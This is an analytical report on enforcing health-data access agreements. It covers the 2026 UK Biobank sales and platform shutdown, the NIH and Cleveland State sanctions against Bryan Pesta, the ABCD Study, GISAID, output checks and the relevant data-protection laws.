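### Who paid for the breaches

UK Biobank learned of the sales only because a stranger emailed it. Within nine days, it had traced the records, written to the hospitals and banned three institutions.

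The penalty fell on the hospitals, however, which had signed agreements with UK Biobank. The two sellers whom the lead researchers identified had not signed one, and neither was registered with the project. The ban on the Second Xiangya Hospital requires it to close all its UK Biobank projects, including those of researchers who had no part in the sale. For the postgraduate, the committee mentions only an order to delete the data, and it mentions no personal penalty for the temporary employee at Tongji.

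The hospitals may have disciplined both of them since. The data protection regulator's criminal inquiry, which reached UK Biobank on 29 April, is the only official threat in the case aimed at individuals, and a seller in China has little reason to fear it.

This fits the prediction that people with little to lose in science are the most likely to sell data. A temporary employee doesn't need UK Biobank's goodwill and may have left the hospital before a ban takes effect. But this is weak evidence, because it involves only two people, and the employers who identified them had reasons to blame someone junior.

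The registered researchers whose accounts the sellers used are more promising targets for deterrence. Their careers depended on access, and UK Biobank knew their names. The committee did not establish whether they lent their logins or were careless with them. UK Biobank had introduced multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. If it was in force at the time, the sellers would probably have needed help from the account holders. A rule that anyone who lends a login personally loses access, whatever the borrower does with it, would reach people with something to lose. Sharing logins is also common enough that UK Biobank could look for it, for example by checking for one account in use on two computers at once.

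None of this proves that the MTA failed to deter misuse. Dozens of people may have considered selling the data and decided against it, and nobody can count them. Three listings across more than 4,000 projects is a low rate of known sales, though most scientists would probably not sell patients' records even without a contract. But a single sale can expose every volunteer. If each of the 28,582 researchers on UK Biobank's mailing list had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of selling the data over the years, there would be about three sellers on average, and about a 6% chance of none. Even an agreement that deterred 99.99% of these users would therefore probably not have prevented every sale.

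The same agreement might have seemed to work at a smaller biobank. With 300 users and the same odds per user, a biobank would have a 97% chance of never having a seller.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that providers should review applicants and also supervise use, in proportion to the risk, for as long as the data exist. That seems right, because in April people whom UK Biobank had never vetted reached the data through projects that it had, as far as anyone knows, approved properly.

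### The closure

UK Biobank shut the platform at the government's request on the morning of 23 April, just before the minister's statement to Parliament. The shutdown stopped analyses that were still running. Researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines, conference papers and paid projects with fixed milestones. UK Biobank waived their storage costs and paid for the interrupted analyses.

UK Biobank told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. In *A message for researchers*, Collins promised in June to provide a detailed timetable for a phased reopening. Collins then said the reopening would start in September, but when the month ended, researchers were still asking on UK Biobank's forum when they could log in. In the meantime, UK Biobank stopped accepting new applications and, according to its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026), postponed the next data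 release to the first half of 2027.

The closure was the heaviest penalty of the affair, and it fell on more than 28,000 people, nearly all of whom had apparently kept to the agreement. It is a poor deterrent, because a seller who has already exported the data loses nothing when the platform closes. Researchers might watch their colleagues more carefully if they know that one person's misuse could set them back half a year. They might also be less willing to report a sale, since the anonymous emailer's report brought months of disruption to the emailer's whole field. UK Biobank depends on people who report misuse, and it would do well to make clear that it closed the platform because users could export records from it, which it should have fixed anyway, and not because someone reported a sale.

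Volunteers learned about the sale from the news. UK Biobank put a statement on its website when the minister spoke, but it did not start emailing about 313,000 people until five days later, and it sent the last of about 112,000 letters on 7 May. The committee found that the delay upset participants more than anything else did.

By 22 May, 276 volunteers had asked to withdraw, and 158 of them, about one in 2,700 of the volunteers UK Biobank could contact, had confirmed. Earlier news stories about Chinese researchers with approved access had led to 166 withdrawals, and stories about insurance companies to 31. About as many volunteers withdrew after a sale of their records as after the stories about lawful use by foreign researchers. Most may have been satisfied with the apology, or few may have seen any point in leaving, because withdrawal would not bring back a copy that had already been sold.

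The numbers are tiny compared with the 1.5 million people who, according to Rocher and Morley, opted out of care.data, a plan for a central database of patients' records in England that collapsed in 2016. UK Biobank's volunteers chose to take part in research and have given it years of their time, so they were likely to be more forgiving than the general public. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) blames "a series of terrible decisions" by the outgoing leadership, a harsher judgement than most volunteers seem to have reached.

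In April, the Health Research Authority, which oversees ethical review of health research in England, was investigating whether there had been a serious breach of the terms of UK Biobank's ethics committee approval, according to its *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026). The approval was due for review that month, and UK Biobank obtained a six-month extension.

### Terms for coming back

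*When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists the three conditions UK Biobank set for reopening the platform. Outside experts had to confirm that it was secure. The government bodies that supply health records had to approve the reopening. Each researcher's institution had to be up to date on its obligations, including confirming data deletion for every project that had ended.

The condition on institutions means that forgotten paperwork from a finished project can hold up colleagues who want to start work again. A university that ignored reminders for three years now faces pressure from its own scientists to find the old server. This threat should work best on universities with active projects and hardly at all on institutions that have lost interest in UK Biobank, which may be the ones most likely to have forgotten a copy. If UK Biobank publishes how many of the 700 respond, the figure will measure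 how much a credible threat adds to a signed promise, but not how many of the confirmations are true.

UK Biobank has also become stricter about GitHub. Collins warned researchers that posting participants' data with their code is a material breach of the MTA and that sanctions will follow. A firm rule may persuade some people to run the checking tool but discourage others from reporting their mistakes.

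Under the September plan, researchers using the reopened platform would at first be able to analyse data but not take out any results. Staff would later check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated check would follow by early 2027. Had these checks been in place in April, the sellers' tables would have had to pass them before leaving the platform. Since July, providers that give users access to genomic data have also had the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) to follow.

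On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met its requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health records. The Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank was still waiting on 13 November, and that there were plans for closer checks on researchers' identities and more active monitoring. At the start of December the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited the university's UK Biobank users to a meeting on the 16th about the "staged reopening". Reopening was evidently under way or close, but it is unclear whether researchers had begun to log in again by 5 December.

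## Breaches that led to sanctions or lawsuits

UK Biobank could ban hospitals, but it had little power over the two people said to have sold its records. NIH had much more power over Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University in Ohio who was personally a party to its data use agreement. After he broke the agreement, he lost his access to NIH data and then his job. Much of the evidence is public because he sued.

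### What Pesta told NIH

Pesta wanted data from a study of about 10,000 young people in the Philadelphia area, including genetic data and the results of mental ability tests. In March 2018 he had discussed a project on race and IQ with John Fuerst, a graduate student. *Pesta v. Cleveland State University* (White, 2025), the federal appeals court's opinion on the lawsuit, describes three requests that the two men then drafted together.

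| Date | What Pesta told NIH he would study | When he closed the project |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Whether the sexes differ in general cognitive ability | June 2019 |
| July 2018 | Whether genetic ancestry predicts mental health | August 2020 |
| September 2018 | How well polygenic scores for education and schizophrenia work across ethnic groups | February 2021 |

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, and a score built from one population's data may predict poorly in another. The September request came closest to describing the project on race and IQ. In one part of the form, Pesta mentioned intelligence alongside education and said he would compare the scores with cognitive ability in White and African American participants separately. He did not say he wanted to explain why the two groups' test results differ.

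Emails that came out in the lawsuit suggest he left this out on purpose. McIntire quotes one in which Fuerst told Pesta that focusing on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get the data. Emil Kirkegaard, the leading figure in the group that claimed to have UK Biobank's data, suggested using medical terms to mask the nature of studies when applying for other datasets. Pesta denies misleading NIH.

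He was more open with his university. Eight days before the September request, he asked for a paid sabbatical to study why some people, and some groups of people, are smarter than others, and whether ancestry predicts cognitive ability. Cleveland State approved the sabbatical. The university is also a party to every data use agreement, so in little more than a week it had both an accurate description of the project and a misleading one, but apparently nobody compared them.

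In the Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data*, Hammer Breslow and Smith argue that repositories should assume some applicants are acting in bad faith. They recommend verifying applicants' identities, auditing users and making the data harder to copy. Identity checks would not have stopped Pesta, who gave his true identity. He had a permanent post, a university's backing and plausible research topics, so a committee reading his forms had little reason to refuse him.

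### How the breaches came to light

In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Kirkegaard and Jordan Lasker published a paper in *Psych*, an online journal that Pesta edited. They claimed that genes might partly explain the gap in test scores between African Americans and European Americans. Other scientists criticised them for discounting non-genetic explanations. The paper's only measure of the families' social circumstances was the parents' education.

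Poor science does not breach a data use agreement, but the team had also broken rules that apply to any user. The Philadelphia data did not record skin colour, so the team estimated it by uploading participants' genetic data to HIrisPlex-S, a web tool on a server in the Netherlands that predicts skin, hair and eye colour from DNA. NIH had not approved the transfer. Pesta called this an oversight and said that NIH had let other researchers use the same tool. He and his co-authors had named the tool in the paper, so any reader who knew NIH's rules could have spotted the problem.

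Pesta also left the paper out of his yearly report. He renewed the July request on 29 August without mentioning the paper, although the journal had accepted it the day before. It was published the day after. He read the agreement as requiring him to report only official publications at renewal. But users are asked at renewal how they have used the data, "including publications or presentations", so his reading was strained, even if sincere.

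Researchers at other universities, among them the geneticist Kevin Bird, complained in September 2019. On 19 September, NIH wrote to Pesta, ordered him to stop all work on the Philadelphia data and asked how the paper fitted his September request. Cleveland State left the matter to NIH. In December, NIH and Cleveland State both approved the renewal of the same request.

NIH did not announce its findings until 27 May 2021, 20 months after its first letter. About a year into its investigation, it approved Pesta's request for a second set of children's data, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. When McIntire asked why, NIH did not answer. Whatever the reason, treating a user under investigation much like any other applicant weakens the threat that scientists who breach an agreement will lose future access.

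### The three-year ban

NIH found that Pesta had done research that the July request did not cover, uploaded data to an unapproved service and failed to report the paper on race and intelligence. It barred him for three years from requesting data or being named on anyone else's request. It also ordered Cleveland State to make sure that Pesta and the Dutch service destroyed their copies of the data, and to explain how it trained its staff.

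The university's provost called this the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a principal investigator. The longest suspension on NIH's published list up to mid-2018 was six months. A scientist who checked that list when Pesta was applying would have expected to lose access for six months at most, and would have found nothing to suggest that a professor might lose tenure.

The finding that Pesta had done research outside the July request rested on a companion analysis of Hispanic Americans, not on the paper that caused the complaints. Pesta had disclosed this work himself in the report he filed when he closed the July project. GAO had described committees checking such reports for research outside the approved scope, and in this case a report did provide the evidence. However, NIH was already scrutinizing Pesta, and a more careful rule-breaker would have written a vaguer report.

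Pesta appealed, arguing that his September request covered the work. NIH rejected the appeal in August 2021, saying that the research did not match the July request, whatever he had proposed in other projects. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Kelly, complains that NIH punished Pesta for research it had approved under a different request. White answers that the September request did not cover it either. Pesta had proposed to compare methods of building polygenic scores, but he published conclusions about the causes of racial differences. When NIH first wrote to him, he admitted that he had not yet written anything on the methods.

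White has the stronger argument, but NIH made its decision look weaker than it was by judging the work against only one request. When a scientist holds several approvals for the same data, neither the scientist nor NIH can easily tell which one covers a given analysis. NIH could avoid this by asking users to name the request that covers each paper.

By the time of the appeal, NIH was also complaining that Fuerst apparently still had Philadelphia data and refused to destroy them. Because Pesta had told NIH that Fuerst was his research assistant and needed no application of his own, Pesta was responsible for Fuerst's conduct, but NIH had no direct way to penalise Fuerst.

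### How the university came to dismiss him

Cleveland State reprimanded Pesta in June 2021. According to Kelly, it also required more training and denied him merit raises for three years. In July it appointed three academics to investigate him for research misconduct. Its rules defined misconduct as a serious departure from accepted practice committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and excluded honest mistakes.

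The investigators upheld four charges against Pesta. He had used the data without authorisation, by going beyond the July request and by uploading records to HIrisPlex-S. He had done both without asking the university's ethics board. He had not told the university about money from a foundation he and Fuerst ran, which had paid for a computer and some of Fuerst's expenses. His name had also appeared on a paper that Fuerst published after NIH refused permission. Fuerst had kept asking, received no reply and treated the silence as consent.

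The provost, Laura Bloomberg, added that Pesta had analysed the data on a personal computer after telling the university he would use its laptop. She proposed dismissing him, and a panel that included officials of Pesta's union agreed unanimously. The university dismissed him in February 2022, two and a half years after the paper appeared. The union declined to take the case to arbitration because it expected to lose.

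Cleveland State did not act on the complaints in 2019, and it opened its own inquiry only after NIH had punished Pesta and questioned the university's training. The judges accepted that the university was worried about its standing with NIH, which it depended on. NIH's power over the university ended Pesta's career, which NIH could not have done by itself. Macaulay found that businesses make each other keep their commitments in much the same way, because each can withhold future business.

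### Did the university punish his views?

Cleveland State is a public university, so the US Constitution limits its power to punish staff for what they say. Pesta had to show that the content of his paper was a motivating factor in the decision to investigate and dismiss him. If he could, the university would have to prove it would have done the same anyway.

Pesta had some evidence that the investigation was unfair. While the investigators were drafting their report, one emailed the others that they had "not used strong enough language" about his subject matter being unethical. Another answered "no" when Pesta's lawyer asked whether colleagues who thought the research harmful could proceed fairly. The university's rules entitled Pesta to submit written questions to witnesses, but the investigators never passed his on.

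On 4 November 2025 the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, ruled against him. The investigators had left much of the disputed language out of the final report, and the one who answered "no" seemed to have misunderstood the question. The university had known the subject of the research since the sabbatical application and had not objected. White said the failure to pass on the questions was concerning and accepted that there had been one or two procedural shortcomings. But she concluded that no reasonable jury could find that the paper's content motivated the dismissal, and that the university would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling the data and misleading NIH.

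The ruling against Pesta clarifies less about how far universities may discipline academics who work on controversial topics than Bloomberg Law's *Professor Loses Appeal Over Firing for Racial IQ Gap Article* (2025) suggests. The appeals court marked the opinion as not recommended for publication, so later panels need not follow it. The court also did not decide whether the university could have dismissed him for the paper itself. The trial judge had suggested that it probably could have, because Pesta wrote the paper as part of his job.

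The Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025, and Pesta petitioned the US Supreme Court in 2026. Kelly wants the Court to rule that a state university may punish a professor's speech only if the professor knowingly or recklessly said something false. He points out that Cleveland State never tried to show that Pesta had falsified his conclusions. But that rule would matter only if the university dismissed Pesta for his speech, and two courts have found that it did not. The petition does not appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) of 29 June, and no decision on it has turned up.

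Kelly's stronger point is that Cleveland State kept certifying Pesta's compliance after receiving the complaints, and that it disciplined nobody else. White thought this was negligent at most. Anyone at Cleveland State who signed such a form without checking could reasonably conclude that doing so carried little risk.

Even if the paper's subject played no part in the penalty, Bird and the other critics read the paper closely because they objected to its conclusions. A team that had uploaded the same records to the same server for a study of asthma would probably have drawn no complaints. Enforcement that depends on complaints will therefore fall mostly on research that other scientists dislike. That is a reason for NIH to check a random sample of projects as well, so that users whose work offends nobody also face some risk.

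### The ABCD Study

The data that NIH released to Pesta during its investigation came from more than 11,000 American children. The ABCD Study has followed them since they were about nine or ten, with brain scans, DNA samples and repeated tests. According to the ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, Pesta gave NIH misleading information to get the data, used them for purposes outside his request and shared them without approval.

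The scientists who run the ABCD Study learned of the misuse when another researcher alerted them to social media posts, according to their *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*. NIH revoked Pesta's access and told him to delete the data. Pesta had told the university that he had destroyed the Philadelphia data, but he could not say for certain whether Fuerst had copied them from the computer in his home.

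The scientists object that the New York Times credited Pesta with 16 articles using ABCD data when he had published none. McIntire's article credits "at least 16 papers" to the group, and notes that NIH suspended Pesta before he had published anything from the data. The two accounts therefore largely agree. The person who did publish from the data had no access of his own for NIH to suspend.

The scientists are less convincing about the breach itself. They say they didn't publicise the early reports partly because "no confidential information was breached", meaning that the files contained no names or addresses. They add that they would have reported a breach of data protections at once. But they also state that Pesta gave records to an unauthorised person, which is one of the main things the agreement forbids. Parents who had heard that scientists would keep their children's information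 safe probably assumed this included limiting who could hold the files.

The scientists also feared that publicity would distress families and spread the group's claims. Several families told McIntire that the study should have informed them of the misuse. The leaders of the Philadelphia study did not tell their participants either, reasoning that nobody had disclosed the children's identities. Such silence also weakens deterrence, because other users cannot learn from a penalty they never hear about.

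The group's work continued to circulate after NIH's penalties. Fuerst and his colleagues published a book in 2024 that mentions the ABCD Study about 200 times. Lasker's post on X with a chart about race and brain size, based on ABCD data, drew 670,000 views. McIntire found that ChatGPT and Grok cited some of the papers in answers about race and intelligence, and that Grok had referred X users to the research more than two dozen times in January 2026. The ABCD scientists took the matter to several journal editors and published guidelines on responsible use. Editors can retract journal articles, but they have no power over blogs or charts on social media.

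NIH has since moved the ABCD data to a new portal. Users must complete training in responsible use, pass a knowledge test and process the data on highly secure computers. The test should help people who don't know the rules, but it would not have stopped a group whose emails discussed how to get around them.

The portal also excludes anyone with a record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. Pesta's three-year ban would have ended in May 2024, so this rule may keep him out longer than the ban did.

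The definition of misuse can also change. McIntire reports that in early 2025 NIH revised the access guidelines for one large genetic database, so that their description of stigmatising research no longer mentions skin colour, ancestry or ethnicity. An honest application to use that database for a project like Pesta's might now be more likely to succeed.

### A retracted paper and a broken embargo

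Enforcement was much quicker in 2009, when a team at Yale published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on a gene associated with addiction. The team had lawful access to the data through dbGaP, but had promised not to publish during an embargo that gave the scientists who collected the data time to publish first. The paper appeared a few weeks before the embargo ended and was soon retracted.

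The publication date alone proved the breach. Other scientists had already seen the result, so the depositors lost some of their lead despite the retraction. The Yale team lost little in the long run and published a version of the analysis in another journal in 2011.

### The Havasupai and the Sanger Institute

The Havasupai, a Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, sued over what members had agreed to when they gave blood to Arizona State University researchers in the early 1990s. Members thought the blood was for a study of diabetes, but scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. The Petrie-Flom Center commentary cites the case as an example of research harming a community without any breach of privacy.

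A tribe member discovered the other research in 2003 while attending a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The researchers could point to a consent form that referred broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. The tribe sued and at first lost on a procedural point, then won an appeal that allowed the case to continue. In 2010 the university settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood. The settlement could not undo the publication of the findings, and because the case never reached trial, no court decided whether the consent form covered the research.

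The Havasupai had dealt directly with the university they sued. UK Biobank's volunteers would have a harder time bringing such a suit because they normally cannot enforce its agreement.

African institutions made a similar complaint about the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genetics centre, in 2019. Whistleblowers alleged that Sanger had planned to commercialise a chip for reading genetic variants, developed with DNA from African participants, without the participants' consent or proper agreements with the institutions that supplied the samples. Stellenbosch University in South Africa demanded its samples back. Sanger denied misusing them.

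The allegations remain disputed, so the case is poor evidence of misuse, but it shows how little a supplier can do once samples have left the country. Stellenbosch could ask for the tubes back, but the sequence data would remain wherever Sanger had copied them. The threat of African scientists no longer sending samples to British laboratories probably mattered more.

### GISAID's suspensions

GISAID is a database where laboratories share the genetic sequences of influenza viruses and the virus that causes COVID-19. Its users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences and try to collaborate with them. These terms encourage laboratories to share sequences before publishing by offering some protection against others publishing first.

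In March 2023 an international group of scientists analysed sequences that Chinese researchers had uploaded to GISAID. The sequences came from swabs taken at the Wuhan market linked to the first COVID-19 cases, and showed genetic material from raccoon dogs and other animals in the same places as the virus. GISAID temporarily suspended members of the group for publishing their analysis before the Chinese team published its own. The group replied that it had contacted the Chinese researchers and offered to collaborate.

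"Try to collaborate" is a vague duty, and GISAID decided for itself whether the scientists had met it. Other scientists have complained of losing access without a clear explanation, in some cases after criticising GISAID. Pesta, by comparison, received written findings and could appeal, though only to the agency that had punished him. His university then held its own hearings.

A provider that can cut users off at will has a strong deterrent against misuse, but it may also deter legitimate behaviour. During an outbreak, a scientist who fears suspension might withhold an analysis that public health officials need, or avoid criticising the database. GISAID could keep most of the deterrent and avoid much of this problem by publishing its reasons for suspending users and letting someone independent hear appeals.

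### Who sues over materials

Some of the best-known lawsuits over research materials concern property or money. When the prostate cancer surgeon William Catalona left Washington University in St. Louis, about 6,000 patients signed letters asking the university to send their samples to his new employer. The university sued to establish that it owned the collection, and won on appeal in 2007 despite the patients' requests. No patient had complained of misuse.

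In 2012 St. Jude Children's Research Hospital sued the University of Pennsylvania over material transfer agreements (MTAs). A St. Jude scientist had given a Pennsylvania laboratory a genetic construct that directs immune cells to attack leukaemia, and St. Jude claimed that the agreements barred commercial use without its permission. By the time of the suit, the Pennsylvania team had reported striking remissions in leukaemia patients, and the drug company Novartis was about to back the treatment. The university denied any breach. The parties settled in 2015, when Novartis agreed to pay $12.25 million upfront, plus royalties, to the company that had licensed St. Jude's patent.

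Most of the plasmids and seeds that the University of California biologists mailed to one another would never be worth the cost of a lawsuit. St. Jude had a reason to sue because the construct had become valuable and the University of Pennsylvania and Novartis could pay. Research outside an approved project seldom produces anything so valuable. This fits the earlier prediction that damages would do little to prevent such research.

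### Who imposed the penalties

| Who acted | What they did | What they could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Funders and databases | NIH barred Pesta for three years; GISAID suspended users | People who had no access of their own, such as Fuerst |
| Employers | Cleveland State reprimanded and then dismissed Pesta | Co-authors who worked elsewhere |
| Journals | Retraction of the Yale paper | Books, blogs and social media |
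| Courts | Upheld Pesta's dismissal; confirmed Washington University's ownership of its samples | Copies and findings already in circulation |
| Parties settling lawsuits | Arizona State paid the Havasupai; Novartis paid St. Jude's licensee | Breaches that leave nobody with a loss worth suing over |

No court in these cases ordered a scientist to pay damages for breaking a data use agreement. Pesta's case reached the courts only because he sued his employer. The heaviest personal penalty came from that employer, which acted on the findings of a funder it could not risk offending. The threat of such a penalty would do little to deter someone without a research career, or a scientist whose university doesn't need the provider's data or money.

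Pesta, the Yale team and the scientists whom GISAID suspended all drew attention by publishing. The Havasupai learned about the misuse of their samples from a public presentation. Nobody has reported a penalty for analyzing data privately without publishing the results, as Kirkegaard recommended in his email.

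## Promises compared with limits on what users can do

The penalties in these cases came after the offender or a colleague had made something public. Limits on what users can do also restrict people who reveal nothing. Data providers have added technical controls and stricter screening alongside their contracts, and governments have passed laws that bind people who never signed a contract.

### Analysis that stays on the platform

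All of Us is an NIH programme that aims to enrol at least a million people in the United States. In March 2022 it released its first set of nearly 100,000 whole genomes, according to GAO. Approved users analyse the records in a cloud workspace and may take out results but not individual records. The programme still requires a user's institution to sign an agreement, and the user to prove their identity, take training and sign a code of conduct.

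All of Us approves people, whereas dbGaP approves projects. A registered All of Us user can start a new study without asking for approval, but must post a public description of it. Research outside the approved project was the most common breach by dbGaP users up to 2018, but it can hardly happen on All of Us. A provider that asks for fewer promises will record fewer breaches, even if its users behave no better.

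On All of Us, software raises an alert when a user moves an unusual amount of data off the platform, and staff audit a random selection of projects. The audits can catch misuse by users who publish nothing. No count of violations has turned up, so it's unclear how often the alerts and audits find any.

Alerts based on volume can miss small files that contain sensitive data. A table giving the month of birth and one diagnosis for each of 500,000 people takes up about 10 megabytes, less than some sets of figures for a journal article. After the April 2026 listings, UK Biobank first planned a strict limit on the size of exported files, with daily monitoring, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. That plan had the same weakness. UK Biobank later chose to allow no exports until it could check them.

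### How an output check works

UK Biobank's platform failed in April because users could export a table of records as if it were a result. An output check puts a gate at that point. UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), an invitation to software firms to bid for the work, describes an automated version that would work roughly like this:

1. A researcher asks to take files out, and the system moves them into a holding area.
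2. One program scans the files for sensitive information and scores how much they would disclose.
3. A second program scores the researcher's credibility, based on their record with UK Biobank.
4. The system combines the scores and rates the request green (release), red (refuse) or amber (unclear).
5. Staff review the amber requests, and the researcher's score determines how they do it.

Individual records are the easiest to look for, but a results table can disclose something about a person without containing any records. If a table shows one man in his seventies with a rare disease in a small district, his neighbours may be able to work out who he is. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes rules for published results, which include suppressing very small numbers and rounding others to at least the nearest five. All of Us forbids users to publish counts of 20 people or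 fewer. A trained AI model is harder still to check, because no one can read through it for records.

The credibility score is the weakest part of the design. The people said to have listed records for sale in April used the accounts of registered colleagues, so the program would have scored the colleagues instead. A borrowed account with a good score would make an unclear file more likely to get through. UK Biobank could use the score only to add scrutiny.

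### What the gate costs

UK Biobank estimated that checking requests manually would need more than 80 full-time staff. If a request takes half an hour, 80 people could handle about 264,000 a year, or about nine for each of the 28,582 researchers on its mailing list. At £50,000 per employee, they would cost £4 million a year. That is a lot for a charity, but only about £140 per researcher, and UK Biobank already charges for access. Recruiting and training 80 checkers may have been the bigger obstacle.

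The tender put the automated rating software at £2 million before tax, over at least three years, and left the user interface to a separate contract. UK Biobank also argued in the tender that manual checks are not failsafe, since people miss things in large files. The software was late. In April Collins expected it around the end of 2026, but the committee's detailed schedule in June had it in place between April and June 2027.

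Automation won't remove the need for staff. Suppose that the software handles the same 264,000 requests a year, that one in 10,000 contains records that should not leave, and that the software wrongly stops 2% of the harmless requests. It would stop about 5,300 harmless requests a year and at most 26 bad ones. Staff who find that nearly every stopped request is harmless will be tempted to approve them all without checking.

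The main drawback for researchers is waiting. An analyst who notices a mislabelled axis after exporting a figure has to join the queue again. Some researchers also lose access to tools they normally use. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* allows temporary exemptions where the platform lacks specialised software or enough computing power, or where cloud costs are prohibitive. A laboratory that owns powerful computers gets no benefit from them if it has to rent the platform's.

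An output check can also give researchers data they would not otherwise get. In 2025 UK Biobank agreed with NHS England and the government that it would not put family doctors' records on its platform until it had an output check. Many epidemiologists would probably accept a few days' delay per file in exchange for those records.

UK Biobank is also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources. Without such controls, a user could bring in a list of names, birth dates and operations, match it with the records inside the platform, and leave with only a name written on paper, which no output check would detect.

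The same problem limits hosted platforms generally. According to the letter in Nature, remote analysis would reduce the risk but can't fully prevent misuse by authorised users. If someone ran a forbidden study inside the platform and exported a table of averages, the file would pass every check.

Hosted platforms therefore still rely on sanctions. Genomics England, a government-owned company, lets approved researchers analyse patients' genomes inside its own research environment. If a user deliberately breaches its security, the company can ban the user's whole institution, according to its *Data security and you*. This ban threatens the same people as UK Biobank's, but nobody at a banned institution should have a copy of the data to keep using.

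### Refusing applicants from some countries

A provider can also refuse people it considers too risky. In April 2024, NIH stopped accepting new requests for controlled-access data from institutions in what the US government calls countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. A year later it barred institutions there from its controlled-access repositories, so even researchers who had kept to their agreements lost access.

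None of the 40 NIH violation cases that GAO reviewed involved the countries covered by the ban, so the records offer little support for it. They are also weak evidence against it. If one user in 20 had been in those countries and had broken the rules as often as everyone else, there would still have been about a 13% chance that none of the 40 cases involved them.

The better argument for the ban concerns foreign governments rather than breaches by scientists. US intelligence officials have warned since 2021 that foreign governments could use Americans' genomic data to build profiles for surveillance or coercion. A researcher in Beijing might intend to honour a data use agreement and still have to hand over the files if the state demanded them. NIH has no contract with the Chinese government and could not enforce one, and threatening the researcher with penalties would be pointless.

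However, the ban stops only applicants who are honest about where they work. A check on the institution's address would not have stopped the researcher in China who obtained American children's data by faking a link to an American university. Verifying applicants' identities and employers would catch more people who lie, and would also apply to those from countries not on the list, but it would cause some delay for everybody.

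A similar ban would harm science more at UK Biobank, where a fifth of successful applications came from China. Whether it would be worthwhile depends on how much the provider fears foreign governments. It would be a crude way to stop sales, because it would remove thousands of law-abiding users to exclude a few sellers. The law-abiding users presumably included the informant who revealed the sales.

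### Security standards that users certify themselves

Since January 2025, NIH has required institutions that receive controlled-access genomic data to meet the security standard NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote the standard for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Its requirements include encryption, access logs and multi-factor authentication.

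When institutions request the data, they attest that they comply with the standard. The standard is technical, but NIH relies mostly on universities to report whether they meet it, so it is another promise, although a more specific one. It should still do some good, because a computing department that has to work through a long checklist will probably fix some of the gaps it finds.

In December 2025 NIH proposed a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, which would specify types of human data that researchers must share only under controlled access. It also proposed changes to its Genomic Data Sharing Policy, including for imputation servers. These services fill gaps in a researcher's genetic data by comparing the data with a reference collection that the researcher never sees.

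NIH took comments until 18 March 2026. Its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* lists 142 of them, from universities, scientific societies, data archives and individuals. Two neuroscientists objected to the security standard on the first day. Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that scientists at poorer institutions can't readily meet it, so requiring it for de-identified data "effectively prevents data sharing". Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, supported protecting participants but called the blanket requirement "disproportionately burdensome", because the standard was meant for government information that could affect national security.

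The objection carries some weight because Tapert helps to lead the ABCD Study, whose data Pesta misused. The standard mainly protects against intruders and stolen laptops, but Pesta had approved access and gave records to someone who had none. Security breaches accounted for seven of GAO's 40 cases, so a better-protected server would not prevent most violations.

However, both objections are to each university having to build its own secure system. A small college could meet the standard more easily by using a platform that NIH or a contractor had already secured, provided it could afford the computing charges. People are also more likely to comment on a draft policy if they expect it to burden them. No final version of the policy has turned up.

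### What the law adds

Section 170 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for anyone, including a student with a borrowed login, to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without consent. Offering to sell data obtained this way is also an offence, and an advertisement counts as an offer. If the April listings contained personal data as the Act defines it, prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone bought it.

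The offence also covers keeping data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them when they were obtained. It could arguably apply to a laboratory that knowingly keeps UK Biobank's records after its agreement has expired, and a warning about this offence would alarm a university more than another reminder to fill in a form.

Section 171 covers re-identification without the consent of the organisation that de-identified the data. It includes defences for people who reasonably believe that the individual concerned would consent, and for journalism and research in the public interest. A reporter who looks up a willing volunteer, as the Guardian's did, should therefore have a defence. Scientists who test how well a dataset hides people's identities also have a defence if they notify the regulator or the data's owner within 72 hours. Without this defence, the law would deter the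 people most likely to find weaknesses in de-identification.

Both offences carry only fines, whereas unauthorised access to a computer carries up to two years in prison under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In 2018 a British car repair worker, Mustafa Kasim, went to prison for six months after using colleagues' logins to look at customers' records. The Act can apply to someone abroad if the computer is in Britain, and UK Biobank's platform runs on servers there. Someone in China who used a borrowed login to get into the platform would therefore come under British criminal law, although British police would still have to get hold of the suspect.

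The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, issued in January 2025, is aimed at organisations that supply data. It prohibits or restricts transactions that would give six countries of concern, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' data. Human genome data counts as "bulk" when it covers more than 100 people, even if their names have been removed. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

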